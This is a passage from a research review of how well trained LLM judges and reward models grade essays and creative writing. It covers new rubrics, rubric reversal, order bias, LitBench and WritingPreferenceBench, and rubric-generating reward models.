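| Both | 69.2 | 63.0 | 83% |

Supervised fine-tuning usually lost the least accuracy, mainly because it had gained the least from training. All three recipes kept between 80% and 85% of their improvement on new questions, and the combined recipe always scored well above supervised fine-tuning. Accuracy on new questions is therefore a better basis for choosing a recipe than the size of the drop.

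All of these questions have answers that a program can check, which may make the drop larger than it would be for writing. In training, a judge reads several times through GPT-4o's reasoning about the same maths problem. It could memorise the solution and then recognise the right answer in new responses to that problem, whereas an essay question has no solution to memorise.

In other respects, judging writing is harder. The better answer in this study was always the correct one, so the criterion never changed, and the labels remain valid whichever model wrote the answer. When a new model writes better or stranger stories, new human ratings are needed to check whether the judge is still accurate.

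### New essay questions and different students

In essay scoring, a "prompt" is the question the student answers, and cross-prompt scoring means grading essays on questions that were not in the training data. The usual test is to train on all the questions but one, grade essays on the one left out, and repeat this for each question. *ICLE++* (2026) points out that ASAP, the standard dataset for this test, contains narrative essays, persuasive essays and essays about a source text, so a new question can also mean a new kind of writing.

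In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) changed the questions but kept the kind of writing the same. Gayed used LoRA to train Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, on only 480 argumentative essays answering two questions from the TOEFL English test. The model received the full TOEFL rubric and learned to output only a score. Gayed then tested it on 12,100 essays answering eight other questions. The published human scores for these essays are low, medium or high, so Gayed converted the model's scores to the same three bands.

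The model chose the right band for 78% of the essays, compared with 54% for always answering "medium", and its quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.70. It was off by two bands on only two essays. Kappa ranged from 0.68 to 0.73 across the eight questions, and it was not clearly higher on the two questions closest in topic to the training questions. An earlier version of the grader reached 0.83 on essays answering the training questions, but that figure comes from a finer scale and a different sample, so the gap doesn't measure how much accuracy the grader loses on new questions.

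One possible reason 480 essays are enough is that the model can already tell good essays from bad ones before training. *Activations as Features* (2025) supports this idea with simple linear models that predict essay scores from the internal activations of Qwen3-8B, whose weights stay fixed. On questions left out of training, these linear models outperformed KAES, an earlier essay-scoring system, by nearly 10% on average.

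Gayed's model agreed with human raters on 78% of essays overall, but agreement varied between groups of students. The test set has 1,100 essays from speakers of each of 11 languages. Within every band, the model gave speakers of European languages scores 0.2 to 0.3 points higher on the five-point scale than speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Among essays that human raters had placed in the low band, it agreed on 66% of those by the East Asian group but only 48% of those by the European group. It rated nearly all the others medium.

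Uneven training data doesn't explain the pattern. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote similar numbers of the training essays (56 and 52), but the model scored Korean speakers below average for their band and Spanish speakers above it. Gayed leaves two explanations open. The model may penalise features of English typical of some first languages, or the essays may really differ in quality within a band, since each band covers three half-point steps.

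The published figures give the second explanation some support. Across the 11 languages, the model's tendency to score a group high correlates at 0.94 with the share of that group's essays that human raters placed in the high band. If one group writes better essays overall, its medium essays will probably also sit nearer the top of the medium band. But a biased model could produce the same correlation if it had learned to treat signs of a writer's first language as signs of quality. The original half-point scores would help show which explanation is right, but the public dataset doesn't include them.

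### The 2024 case against trained judges

Neither study changed the criteria. In 2024, several researchers doubted that a trained judge could handle new criteria at all. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) ran four published judges on one another's tests. The first two columns show the percentage of verdicts that matched the label when the judge compared two answers. The last column shows the correlation between the judge's scores and GPT-4's on the Prometheus test.

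| Judge | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Prometheus test |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM (7B) | 82.4 | 68.2 | 0.38 |
| PandaLM (7B) | 66.4 | 69.0 | 0.39 |
| Auto-J (13B) | 77.8 | 72.2 | 0.59 |
| Prometheus (13B) | 24.6 | 29.0 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 0.74 |

Prometheus, which was trained only to score single answers, did very poorly at choosing between two. Having it score the two answers separately raised its accuracy on the JudgeLM test to 54%, still far below the other judges. Auto-J did best on the other judges' tests, and it was the only one of the four trained both to score single answers and to compare pairs.

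All four judges did worse than chance on pairs in which the wrong answer is the more polished one, while GPT-4 was right 64–77% of the time. Rewriting the prompts of Auto-J and Prometheus to ask about a specific quality, such as factual accuracy or toxicity, did not improve their results, except on a safety test, where Auto-J rose from 72% to 87%.

Huang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had turned the judges into task-specific classifiers, which had learned to sort one kind of input but could no longer follow instructions. To test this, they trained DeBERTa on the same data. DeBERTa is a much smaller model that outputs a label or score and can't write text, but it came within about a point of JudgeLM on JudgeLM's own test and reached 0.81 on the Prometheus test. These results fit their argument, although a judge can do well on the Prometheus test without using a rubric.

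One recommendation is to use a trained judge only for items on which it is confident and send the rest to GPT-4. Sending half of the items to GPT-4 raised the average score across four tests from 69.7 with JudgeLM alone to 77.5, close to the 78.9 of GPT-4 alone.

Results were similar on *JudgeBench* (2024), a set of difficult answer pairs, where most trained judges scored below chance. The exceptions came from the company Skywork, whose training raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by more than 12 points, so fine-tuning didn't always make a judge worse on unfamiliar material.

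Some of these weaknesses came from training on a single format with a fixed prompt, whereas R3 handles three formats with one model. Including a rubric in every training prompt was not enough, since Prometheus was trained on 1,000 rubrics and still did badly in these tests. Essay scoring has provided better evidence on new criteria.

### Essays scored on rubrics left out of training

*When Rubrics Change* (Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues, 2026) used 500 school essays that people scored from 0 to 4 on six critical-thinking rubrics, two for each of three skills. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the four rubrics for two of the skills and tested it on the two for the third, then repeated this for each skill. They also set aside a fifth of the essays for testing. The table gives accuracy and macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the five score levels.

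| Judge | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Trained, with new essays and new rubrics | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| The same, also trained to label six general traits | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Trained with the test essays' scores on the other four rubrics | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

Training on four rubrics improved scoring on the other two, which a task-specific classifier shouldn't manage. F1 rose by 13 points, but accuracy rose by less than 3. Kumar and colleagues explain that the untrained model gave a few common scores to nearly everything, and that training taught it to use the whole scale. Using the whole scale is useful, but a model can learn how often human graders give each score without getting better at applying the new criteria. With 100 test essays and six rubrics, there are only 600 scores, so the small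 accuracy gain could also be chance.

The six traits matter for most arguments, such as how clearly the essay states its claim and whether it explains how the evidence supports that claim. GPT-4.1 labelled them for every essay, and the judge learned to write the labels before its score. The judge can reuse these intermediate findings under a new rubric. Writing the labels first raised F1 by 5 points, a statistically significant difference.

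The training data for the best Llama judges included the test essays' human scores on the other four rubrics. A teacher who adds a criterion to already graded essays would also have such scores. But a judge could learn from them that a particular essay is strong and then score it highly on any rubric, so these results are weaker evidence that the judge understood the new rubric.

All of these judges were tested on new rubrics, so the comparison shows which training works best but not how much accuracy judges lose on a new rubric. GPT-5 was the most accurate without any training on these essays, but it matched the human score only about half the time. Newer models have surpassed GPT-5.

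### Changing nothing but the rubric

A more direct test is to change the rubric while keeping the text fixed. The studies below did this with general models given a rubric in the prompt, not with models trained as judges.

The simplest way to edit a rubric is to reverse its scale, so that 1 means excellent and 5 means poor. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests this edit with seven judges on five benchmarks. A judge that follows the descriptions should give a 2 where it used to give a 4. The researchers convert each reversed score $s$ back to $6 - s$ and count how often it matches the original. Because judges don't always repeat their own scores, the researchers also run the normal rubric twice and measure how much lower agreement is after the reversal than between those two runs. These are results for four of the judges on the SummEval news summaries.

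| Judge | Agreement, same rubric twice | Agreement, normal and reversed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90% | 65% | 25 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98% | 81% | 17 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 82% | 4 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 78% | 3 points |

Reversing the scale lowered agreement in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and by more than 2 points in 30. Gemma 4 is by far the most consistent of these four when the rubric stays the same, but it is much more sensitive to the reversal than Qwen3.5. A judge that scores consistently may therefore still depend on what the numbers usually mean.

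On the summaries, six of the seven judges were most sensitive when scoring coherence or relevance and least sensitive when checking whether the summary agreed with the article. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that a judge holds to the criteria better when it can check a text against a source. If they are right, essays and stories are among the worst cases, because a judge has little to check them against. Averaging the normal and reversed scores brought the judges slightly closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, but required running each judge twice. Some of that gain may come simply from averaging two attempts.

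The order of the score descriptions can also affect which score a judge chooses. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, shuffled the five descriptions so that each score appeared equally often in each position. An unbiased judge would then choose each position 20% of the time. On a set of short stories, Gemma-3-27B chose the last description 29% of the time and the first 14%, while GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first. The larger GPT-OSS-120B had almost no bias.

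Reordering the descriptions changed which candidate text came top for 15% to 41% of prompts. Averaging over several orders made the most biased judges agree more with people, and three orders gave about two-thirds of the benefit of ten. When a judge scored several criteria at once, their order also affected the scores. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a related problem, that the verdict on one criterion depends on which others are in the same prompt, and proposes further training to address it.

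These edits leave the standard unchanged, so a good judge should give the same verdict. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) instead had Mistral-7B reverse the meaning of criteria that doctors had written for medical chatbot answers. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is the model from which SciRM was built. It changed its verdict in only 17% of cases for one chatbot's answers and 32% for another's.

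Even a perfect judge wouldn't always change its verdict when a criterion is reversed. If a criterion requires the correct dose and its reversal requires an incorrect one, an answer that mentions no dose fails both. Mistral-7B may also have reversed some criteria badly, although the researchers checked the results by hand. Still, these rates are low enough to suggest that a small prompted model's verdict often depends little on the content of the criterion. Training may have corrected this in SciRM, but Şahinuç and colleagues didn't test it on reversed criteria.

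*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) reports that a rubric's content affects how strict a judge is more than the rubric's layout, the rule for combining verdicts or the choice of judge model does. This finding is compatible with the previous one, because a stricter rubric can lower the number of texts that pass even if the judge misapplies it to many of them.

### Which kinds of novelty have researchers tested well?

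Trained judges have been tested thoroughly only on new texts. They keep most of what they have learned when the question or the writer changes, although Gayed's results show that a good average can hide differences between groups of writers. The evidence on new aspects is encouraging but thin. It comes mainly from Kumar and colleagues' six essay rubrics and from the two aspects that Şahinuç and colleagues left out of SciRM's training. In both cases, a judge could have improved by learning the graders' habits. New tasks in open-ended writing have been tested even less. For new scales, the direct evidence here comes from prompted models, and training on one fixed scale could make a judge either better or worse at using another.

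Researchers could use the human-labelled part of RevUtil to test trained judges on a new scale without collecting new labels. Suppose the actionability rubric for review comments became a yes-or-no question about whether the comment states an action. Comments labelled 3 or 5 would be "yes", and those labelled 1, 2 or 4 would be "no". A judge that applies the new rubric would accept the 3s, which state a vague action, and reject the 4s, which only imply a concrete one. A judge that has only learned which comments are better would tend to do the reverse.

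## Can trained judges recognise good creative writing?

Stories and poems rarely come with a rubric, and readers who agree that a story is good may like it for different reasons. Researchers therefore usually test a judge of creative writing by giving it two texts and checking whether it picks the one people preferred.

### Learning from Reddit's votes

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) takes its pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories in reply to a posted idea and readers upvote the ones they like. The forum supplies far more judgements than a research team could pay for, but a story's votes also depend on when its author posted it and how many people saw it.

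The team dropped stories that had fewer than 10 upvotes or were very short or very long, then paired stories written for the same idea. They kept a pair only if the story with more upvotes came later and led by at least a quarter of its own upvotes. Earlier stories have more time to collect upvotes, so a later story that overtakes one probably does so because readers preferred it.

After these steps, the longer story still won in 65% of pairs, perhaps because long stories take longer to write and so appear later. The researchers sorted the pairs by difference in length and removed some until longer stories won about as often as shorter ones, so a judge that always picks the longer story scores about 50%. The finished dataset, LitBench, has 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from 2023 onwards.

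To check whether the cleaning mattered, the team trained a 1-billion-parameter scalar reward model on rougher versions of the data. The model reached only 65% accuracy on the test set when trained on 395,000 pairs prepared without the rule about posting times. With that rule but without the length step, it reached 70% on about a million pairs and strongly preferred longer stories. Training on the much smaller cleaned set gave better results than either. However, the team had cleaned the test set in the same way, which favours the cleaned training data.

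The labels are still noisy, because a story with 14 votes can be labelled better than one with 10. If readers liked two such stories equally and voted independently, chance would produce a gap of at least four votes nearly half the time. Even a perfect judge of what Reddit readers enjoy would therefore get some pairs wrong. *EnGRICH* (2026), which uses LitBench to test generative reward models, notes that the test set repeats some comparisons, so it holds less independent evidence than 2,480 distinct pairs would.

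| Judge | Accuracy on LitBench |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 60% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 71% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 73% |
| Scalar reward model (Llama, 8B) | 78% |
| Generative reward model that answers only "A" or "B" (Qwen, 7B) | 78% |
| Generative reward model that reasons first | 72% |

Two small models trained on the forum's votes clearly beat the best prompted judge of early 2025. To help the prompted judges, the team wrote six prompts, three of which asked which story would get more upvotes on Reddit, and used the one that worked best for each model family on 500 training pairs.

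Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) later reached 80.7% in *UniCreative* with a judge built on Qwen3-8B. The judge writes criteria suited to the request, such as atmosphere for a scary story, and then chooses the better text. They trained it on LitBench's own training pairs and about 6,000 examples of short Chinese greetings.

| Starting model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 47.7% | 72.8% |
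| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.3% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.6% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.8% | 80.7% |

LitBench's labels come from Reddit votes, and these scores measure agreement with those votes. Wei and colleagues wrongly describe the labels as expert annotations and the scores as agreement with proprietary judges. The scores listed for Claude and GPT-4.1 match those Fein and colleagues report for agreement with the Reddit votes. The gain over LitBench's own models may come from the written criteria, but Qwen3-8B is also a better starting point, since it scored 9 points higher than Qwen2.5-7B before any training.

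### A test on machine-written stories

Developers want such judges mainly for machine-written text, so Fein and colleagues also tested the scalar reward model on it. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 LitBench prompts, and the reward model ranked them. The team then had 46 crowd workers in the US and UK compare the top-ranked and bottom-ranked stories for each prompt, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair. The workers chose the top story 57% of the time and the bottom one 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance at predicting their choices.

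The reward model had therefore learned something that carries over to machine-written stories and to readers outside Reddit. The effect is small, though, given that the best and worst of 64 stories should be the easiest pair to tell apart. The 57% is a share of individual votes, so it isn't directly comparable with the 78% on the test set. Because readers' tastes vary, a majority could have agreed with the model on most pairs even if only 57% of all votes did.

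A judge's accuracy can depend heavily on who wrote the stories. *StoryAlign* (2026), a study of reward models for story generation, tested a widely used scoring method on pairs of stories. The method picked the better story 94% of the time when language models had written both, but only 54% of the time when a person had written one.

### Pairs that trained annotators rated

*Beyond Correctness* (2026), by Shuangshuang Ying, Yunwen Li and colleagues, introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts written by twenty language models. The texts in each pair were meant to differ only in matters of taste, so an automatic filter first removed those with factual errors, serious grammatical errors or clear departures from the instructions. Annotators with experience of evaluating creative work then scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 1 means formulaic, 2 means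 competent but predictable, and 3 means creative enough to publish. The team kept a pair if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better, the scores differed by at least a point and the lengths were not too far apart.

The pairs are less closely matched than that suggests. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the others 840, although the medians are closer, at 962 and 792. The annotators' full instructions also allow a score of 1 for a text with awkward wording or in the wrong language, so some pairs may still differ in basic competence. Not all of the texts are creative in the usual sense, since the eight genres include functional documents such as product manuals and meeting minutes.

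Ying and colleagues tested seven reward models and 14 prompted judges, all from 2025 or earlier. The figures are the percentage of pairs on which each model agreed with the annotators.

| Model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| AceMath-7B | Scalar | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 46.8 | 51.2 |
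| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative, reasons first | 81.8 | 73.3 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative, reasons first | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative, reasons first | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | Prompted | 68.7 | 62.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted | 65.7 | 62.7 |
| Claude Opus 4, thinking | Prompted | 61.0 | 56.0 |
| Doubao-1.6-thinking | Prompted | 58.9 | 54.2 |
| Doubao-1.6-thinking-agent | Prompted | 57.6 | 56.2 |
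| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prompted | 57.5 | 52.2 |
| o4-mini | Prompted | 56.6 | 43.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | Prompted | 55.7 | 52.8 |
| Doubao-1.5-Lite | Prompted | 53.7 | 51.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Prompted | 49.3 | 52.0 |
| Doubao-1.6-flash | Prompted | 49.3 | 45.8 |
| Seed-1.6 | Prompted | 48.3 | 45.5 |
| o3, high effort | Prompted | 48.1 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | Prompted | 46.4 | 50.5 |

Across both languages, the scalar models average 52.7% and the prompted judges 53.9%. Ying and colleagues call both results indistinguishable from chance, but guessing would almost never produce RM-Mistral's individual score of 62.6% on 1,200 pairs. AceMath is a reward model for maths, so its low score is weak evidence about scalar models in general. None of the four scalar models had LitBench's advantage of training on preferences between stories.

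The prompted judges weren't guessing either, since guessing would give scores near 50% in every genre. All 14 scored above 50% in Chinese fiction, where Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 80%, but below 50% in Chinese promotional writing, which includes advertisements and speeches, where o3 fell to 28%. They seem to prefer a kind of promotional writing that the annotators dislike, which pulls their averages down towards 50%.

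Ying and colleagues also stress that each model's performance is unstable across genres, with scores ranging from 18.2% to 81.8%. Both extremes come from Chinese poetry, where almost every model's score is a multiple of 1/11. That genre must therefore have only 11 pairs, and the extremes are 2 and 9 correct answers. By the same reasoning, there are about 25 pairs of English poems and 23 of English scripts.

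One row of the published table is probably a copying error. AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres and differ by one point in the eighth (48.0 and 49.0). Two models so different in size and purpose are unlikely to match this closely, and their Chinese scores differ in every genre except non-fiction. Leaving out either English result raises the scalar average only to 53.5%, but the true English score of one of these models is unknown.

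### Is the 81.8% real?

The abstract reports a score of 81.8% for generative reward models that reason before judging, but this is the English score of one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. The other two RM-R1 models, which also learned to reason about pairs through reinforcement learning, scored 56.8% and 62.5%, no better than RM-Mistral.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested the same model on the same benchmark and got 59.8%. Their own judge, Rubric-ARM, writes a rubric before deciding and scored 63.2% in the same comparison.

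| English genre | Ying and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Functional documents | 79.3 | 67.0 |
| Promotional | 76.0 | 57.2 |
| Non-fiction | 91.4 | 53.9 |
| Fiction | 89.6 | 60.0 |
| Funny | 72.9 | 54.6 |
| Poetry | 92.0 | 72.0 |
| Scripts | 85.9 | 47.8 |
| Role-playing | 65.5 | 65.5 |
| All | 81.8 | 59.8 |

A different selection of pairs is unlikely to be the reason, because Xu and colleagues' scores for poems, scripts and role-playing are consistent with the same numbers of English pairs as in the original table. A general difference in set-up is also unlikely, because they got 57.4% for RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B, within a point of the original 56.8%.

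The order of the two texts probably doesn't explain the gap by itself, though Ying and colleagues don't state which order they used. If it did, the model would have to score about 82% in one order and 38% in the other to average 60%. Xu and colleagues compared the model's scores in both orders on six other tests, and they differed by at most 12 points. A different prompt for this one model, or a mistake in extracting its verdicts, could still explain the gap.

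The original paper is also inconsistent about its best results. Its discussion lists 62.5% as the top score for a model tested in both languages, and elsewhere the best Chinese score for a generative model is given as 64.5%, but the table has 73.3%. The lower figures may come from an earlier set of results. The model's 85.9% on English scripts is also impossible with 23 pairs unless it is an average of several runs, because 19 correct answers would give 82.6% and 20 would give 87.0%.

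Xu and colleagues had an interest in showing that their own judge was better, and their table has problems. It lists an average of 60.3% for the judge Rubric-RM, but the genre scores imply about 58%. The 44.7% for RRM-7B seems to come from the Chinese pairs, since its poetry score is 4 out of 11. Still, their figure for RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B is consistent with its genre scores and close to the figures for related models. I think 60% is the safer estimate until someone reproduces the 81.8%.

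### Newer judges and the order of the texts

In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) introduce LongJudgeBench, which includes 263 English and Chinese pairs from WritingPreferenceBench. They test newer judges, showing each pair in both orders and averaging the two results.

A judge that changes its verdict when the texts swap places is right once and wrong once, so it earns exactly half a point for the pair. If $f$ is the share of pairs on which this happens and $a$ is the judge's accuracy on the remaining pairs, then

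$$\text{accuracy} = (1-f)\,a + \frac{f}{2}$$

Chen and colleagues report accuracy and $f$, so we can work out $a$, which is in the last column.

| Judge | Accuracy | Verdict changes with order | Accuracy when the verdict holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 64% | 21% | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B, no thinking | 62% | 16% | 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59% | 18% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59% | 43% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58% | 62% | 72% |
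| Kimi-K2.6 | 56% | 11% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 46% | 55% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51% | 79% | 55% |

The newer judges did no better than those of 2025. With 263 pairs, the sampling error is about 3 points, so most of the ranking is uncertain. Even so, a score above 70% for any of these judges would be surprising.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash gives the same verdict in both orders on only 100 pairs and is right on 72 of them. If it favoured the same position on all the others, it would score 89% on a benchmark that always put the better text in that position and 27% on one that always put it in the other. Single-order results for a judge like this are therefore nearly meaningless. Kimi-K2.6 almost always gives the same verdict in both orders but is often wrong. A user could run a judge in both orders and set aside the pairs on which its verdict changes, but with DeepSeek-V4-Flash that would leave most pairs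 undecided.

Giving the judges a rubric helped only GPT-5.2, whose accuracy rose by 4.6 points. The other judges' accuracy stayed the same or fell by up to 1.3 points. On research reports in the same benchmark, a rubric often raised accuracy by 10 points or more, so the judges could use a rubric when its criteria were more concrete.

### Does written reasoning help?

In the most direct comparison, LitBench (Fein et al.) trained generative reward models either to answer with a single letter or to reason first. Reasoning lowered accuracy from 78% to 72%. Larger models lost less, and the best reasoning version reached about 74%. LitBench suggests that step-by-step reasoning adds noise when a model judges a narrative.

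Another explanation is that the models learned their reasoning from GPT-4.1, which agrees with Reddit's votes only 70% of the time. Imitating it may have made them worse at predicting those votes. The judge from *UniCreative* writes criteria before its verdict and still does better than the single-letter models, which suggests that writing something first isn't harmful in itself.

Reinforcement learning reduces this problem because it rewards correct verdicts. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained such a judge from Qwen3-32B-Base. The judge writes principles for the request, criticises both texts and scores each from 0 to 10. Training began with 1,000 examples of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reasoning, limited to pairs that Claude had judged correctly whichever text came first. The next stage used GRPO and gave the full accuracy reward only when the judge scored the better text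 at least 2 points higher. They also trained a scalar reward model and tested both models on two private sets of Chinese writing.

| Judge | Cultural and creative writing | Everyday messages and posts |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 64.7% | 62.8% |
| Pairwise judge that reasons | 57.5% | 54.8% |
| The same, majority of eight votes | 59.2% | 57.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 53.0% | 46.8% |

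The scalar model scored 7 or 8 points higher than the reasoning judge, but it was trained on 200,000 pairs and the judge on only about 10,000. Jia and colleagues also stopped the judge's training early, because their filter was eventually removing more than 95% of the data. The filter discarded items on which the judge's sampled verdicts were all right or all wrong, since these give GRPO no training signal. The comparison therefore doesn't show which kind of model would do better with equal training.

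*RMGAP* (2026), which tests how well reward models handle varied preferences, found a similar pattern. A scalar model from Skywork scored 67.7% on writing, while a generative verifier scored 62.4%, down from 65.7% on reasoning tasks. The paper suggests that long texts vary more in surface features, which may distract generative models from the style they are supposed to judge.

Reasoning has little effect on the accuracy of prompted judges. On WritingPreferenceBench, Ying and colleagues found almost no correlation between a judge's reasoning ability and its accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that thinking raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 2 points, or six pairs out of 263, but made it more sensitive to the order of the texts in a pair.

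There is no reliable evidence that reasoning makes judgements of taste more accurate, apart from the 81.8% result that Xu and colleagues couldn't reproduce. For someone who only needs to pick the better of two stories, a scalar or single-letter model is worth trying first because it is much cheaper to run.

### Do upvotes and expert ratings measure the same thing?

None of these studies collected upvotes and expert ratings for the same stories, so there is no direct answer. Two prompted judges have scores on both main tests, and they agreed more often with Reddit upvotes (LitBench) than with trained annotators (WritingPreferenceBench). DeepSeek-R1 scored 71% on LitBench and 49% on the English half of WritingPreferenceBench, and o4-mini scored 70% and 57%. WritingPreferenceBench's extra genres don't explain the gap, since the two judges scored even lower on its English fiction alone, at 41%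 and 56%.

The tests also differ in other ways. People wrote the LitBench stories, while language models wrote the others. The LitBench prompts were chosen to predict the labels, whereas WritingPreferenceBench's prompt asked about creativity, style and emotional effect. To separate these causes, experts would have to compare a few hundred LitBench pairs without seeing the votes. Their agreement with the votes would be most informative when compared with their agreement with one another.

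We should expect some difference because the datasets judge writing by different standards. When Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs, they found that winners often had a twist, a punchline or clever wordplay, and that losers tended to be dry or confusing. They also note that people upvote partly for social reasons, and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and educated. The annotators of WritingPreferenceBench asked whether a text was original and good enough to publish. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) uses 500 story pairs that expert screenwriters judged on qualities such as coherence, consistent characters and dramatic impact.

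Expert labels aren't necessarily better than forum votes, which at least combine the reactions of many readers. Only four people annotated the English half of WritingPreferenceBench, so when a judge disagrees with their labels, the disagreement may only reflect those four people's tastes.

The distinction matters because researchers already use predicted upvotes as a measure of creativity. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a judge to predict Reddit's preferences, then compares models by how often the judge picks their stories. A higher win rate means a model's stories look more like the ones that do well on r/WritingPrompts. They may also be more creative, but the judge's training never required it to distinguish creativity from popularity.

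## Can a judge write its own rubric for a new task?

Someone who wants to grade a new kind of writing may have no rubric for it. Several research groups have therefore split the evaluator into two parts. A rubric generator reads the writing task and lists criteria for a good answer, and a judge then compares two answers by those criteria. In principle, this evaluator can handle a new task without a human-written rubric or further training.

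Unlike the rubrics in earlier sections, the generated ones are short lists of requirements that don't describe what a score of 2 or 4 means, because these systems mostly choose between two answers.

### Learning criteria from pairs of answers

*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) generates rubrics from existing preference data, in which each prompt comes with a preferred answer and a rejected one. A language model sees the prompt, both answers and which one was preferred, then writes criteria that explain the preference. Some criteria are "hard rules", which cover explicit requirements such as a two-paragraph limit, and others are "principles", which cover general qualities such as original imagery. A model can usually get the hard rules from the prompt alone, so seeing both answers helps mainly with the principles.

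The criteria may still fail to explain the preference, so the same model compares the two answers again using the rubric, and the researchers discard the rubric if the verdict contradicts the label. When the data ranks more than two answers, a rubric must lead to the right verdict on at least half of the pairs, and only the correctly judged pairs stay in the dataset. This filter removes rubrics that mislead the model, but it can't show that a rubric helped, because the model will choose an obviously better answer whatever the rubric contains.

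Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-8B separately, one to generate rubrics and one to judge answers. The generator learned to write a rubric from the prompt alone, so it has to predict what will separate good answers from bad ones, but the same rubric can be used for every answer to that prompt. The judge learned to give a verdict from the prompt, the two answers and the rubric. Together the two models form Rubric-RM.

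Rubric-RM chose the better answer 70.1% of the time on ten tests, half of which check whether answers follow explicit instructions. Qwen3-8B without this training, prompted to write a rubric and then judge by it, chose the better answer 57.7% of the time. This comparison doesn't show whether the gain came from better rubrics or better judging, since the team trained both the model that writes the rubrics and the model that judges.

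### Training the judge and the generator in turn

Rubric-RM's training doesn't reward the generator for writing rubrics that its judge can use. Xu and colleagues, largely the same team, addressed this with Rubric-ARM. They first used supervised training to teach two copies of Qwen3-8B to imitate synthetic rubrics and judgements, then switched to reinforcement learning.

Let $x$ be a prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ two answers, and $o^*$ the label showing which one people preferred. The generator $\pi_r$, with weights $\theta_r$, writes a rubric $r$. The judge $\pi_j$, with weights $\theta_j$, gives a verdict $o$. The expected share of correct verdicts is

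$$J(\theta_r,\theta_j)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_1,y_2,o^*)}\;\mathbb{E}_{r\sim\pi_r(\cdot\mid x;\,\theta_r)}\;\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_j(\cdot\mid x,y_1,y_2,r;\,\theta_j)}\big[\mathbf{1}(o=o^*)\big]$$

Training alternates between two objectives:

$$\text{judge: } \max_{\theta_j} J(\theta_r,\theta_j) \qquad\qquad \text{generator: } \max_{\theta_r} J(\theta_r,\theta_j)$$

Both phases maximise the same quantity, but each changes only one model's weights. When the judge trains, the generator writes one rubric per prompt and the judge samples seven judgements with it. Each judgement gets one reward for a correct verdict and another for following the format, which requires an explanation for every criterion. When the generator trains, it samples six rubrics per prompt and the judge gives one verdict with each. A rubric gets a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Both phases use GRPO, and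 the team ran three rounds, each on new data.

The judge trains first because a weak judge gives the generator unreliable rewards. A good rubric may earn 0 because the judge misapplies it, and a useless one may earn 1 because the judge guesses correctly. Xu and colleagues express this as the variance of the generator's updates. If $p(r)$ is the probability that the judge is right with rubric $r$, and $u_r$ is the change in weights that would make $r$ more likely, the variance is

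$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(r)\,(1-p(r))\,\lVert u_r\rVert^2\big]+\mathrm{Var}_r\big(p(r)\,u_r\big)$$

The first term comes from the judge's unpredictability. Its factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.24 for a judge that is right 60% of the time and 0.09 for one that is right 90% of the time. The second term comes from differences between the sampled rubrics. Each rubric is fixed while the judge trains, so the judge's updates have only a term like the first.

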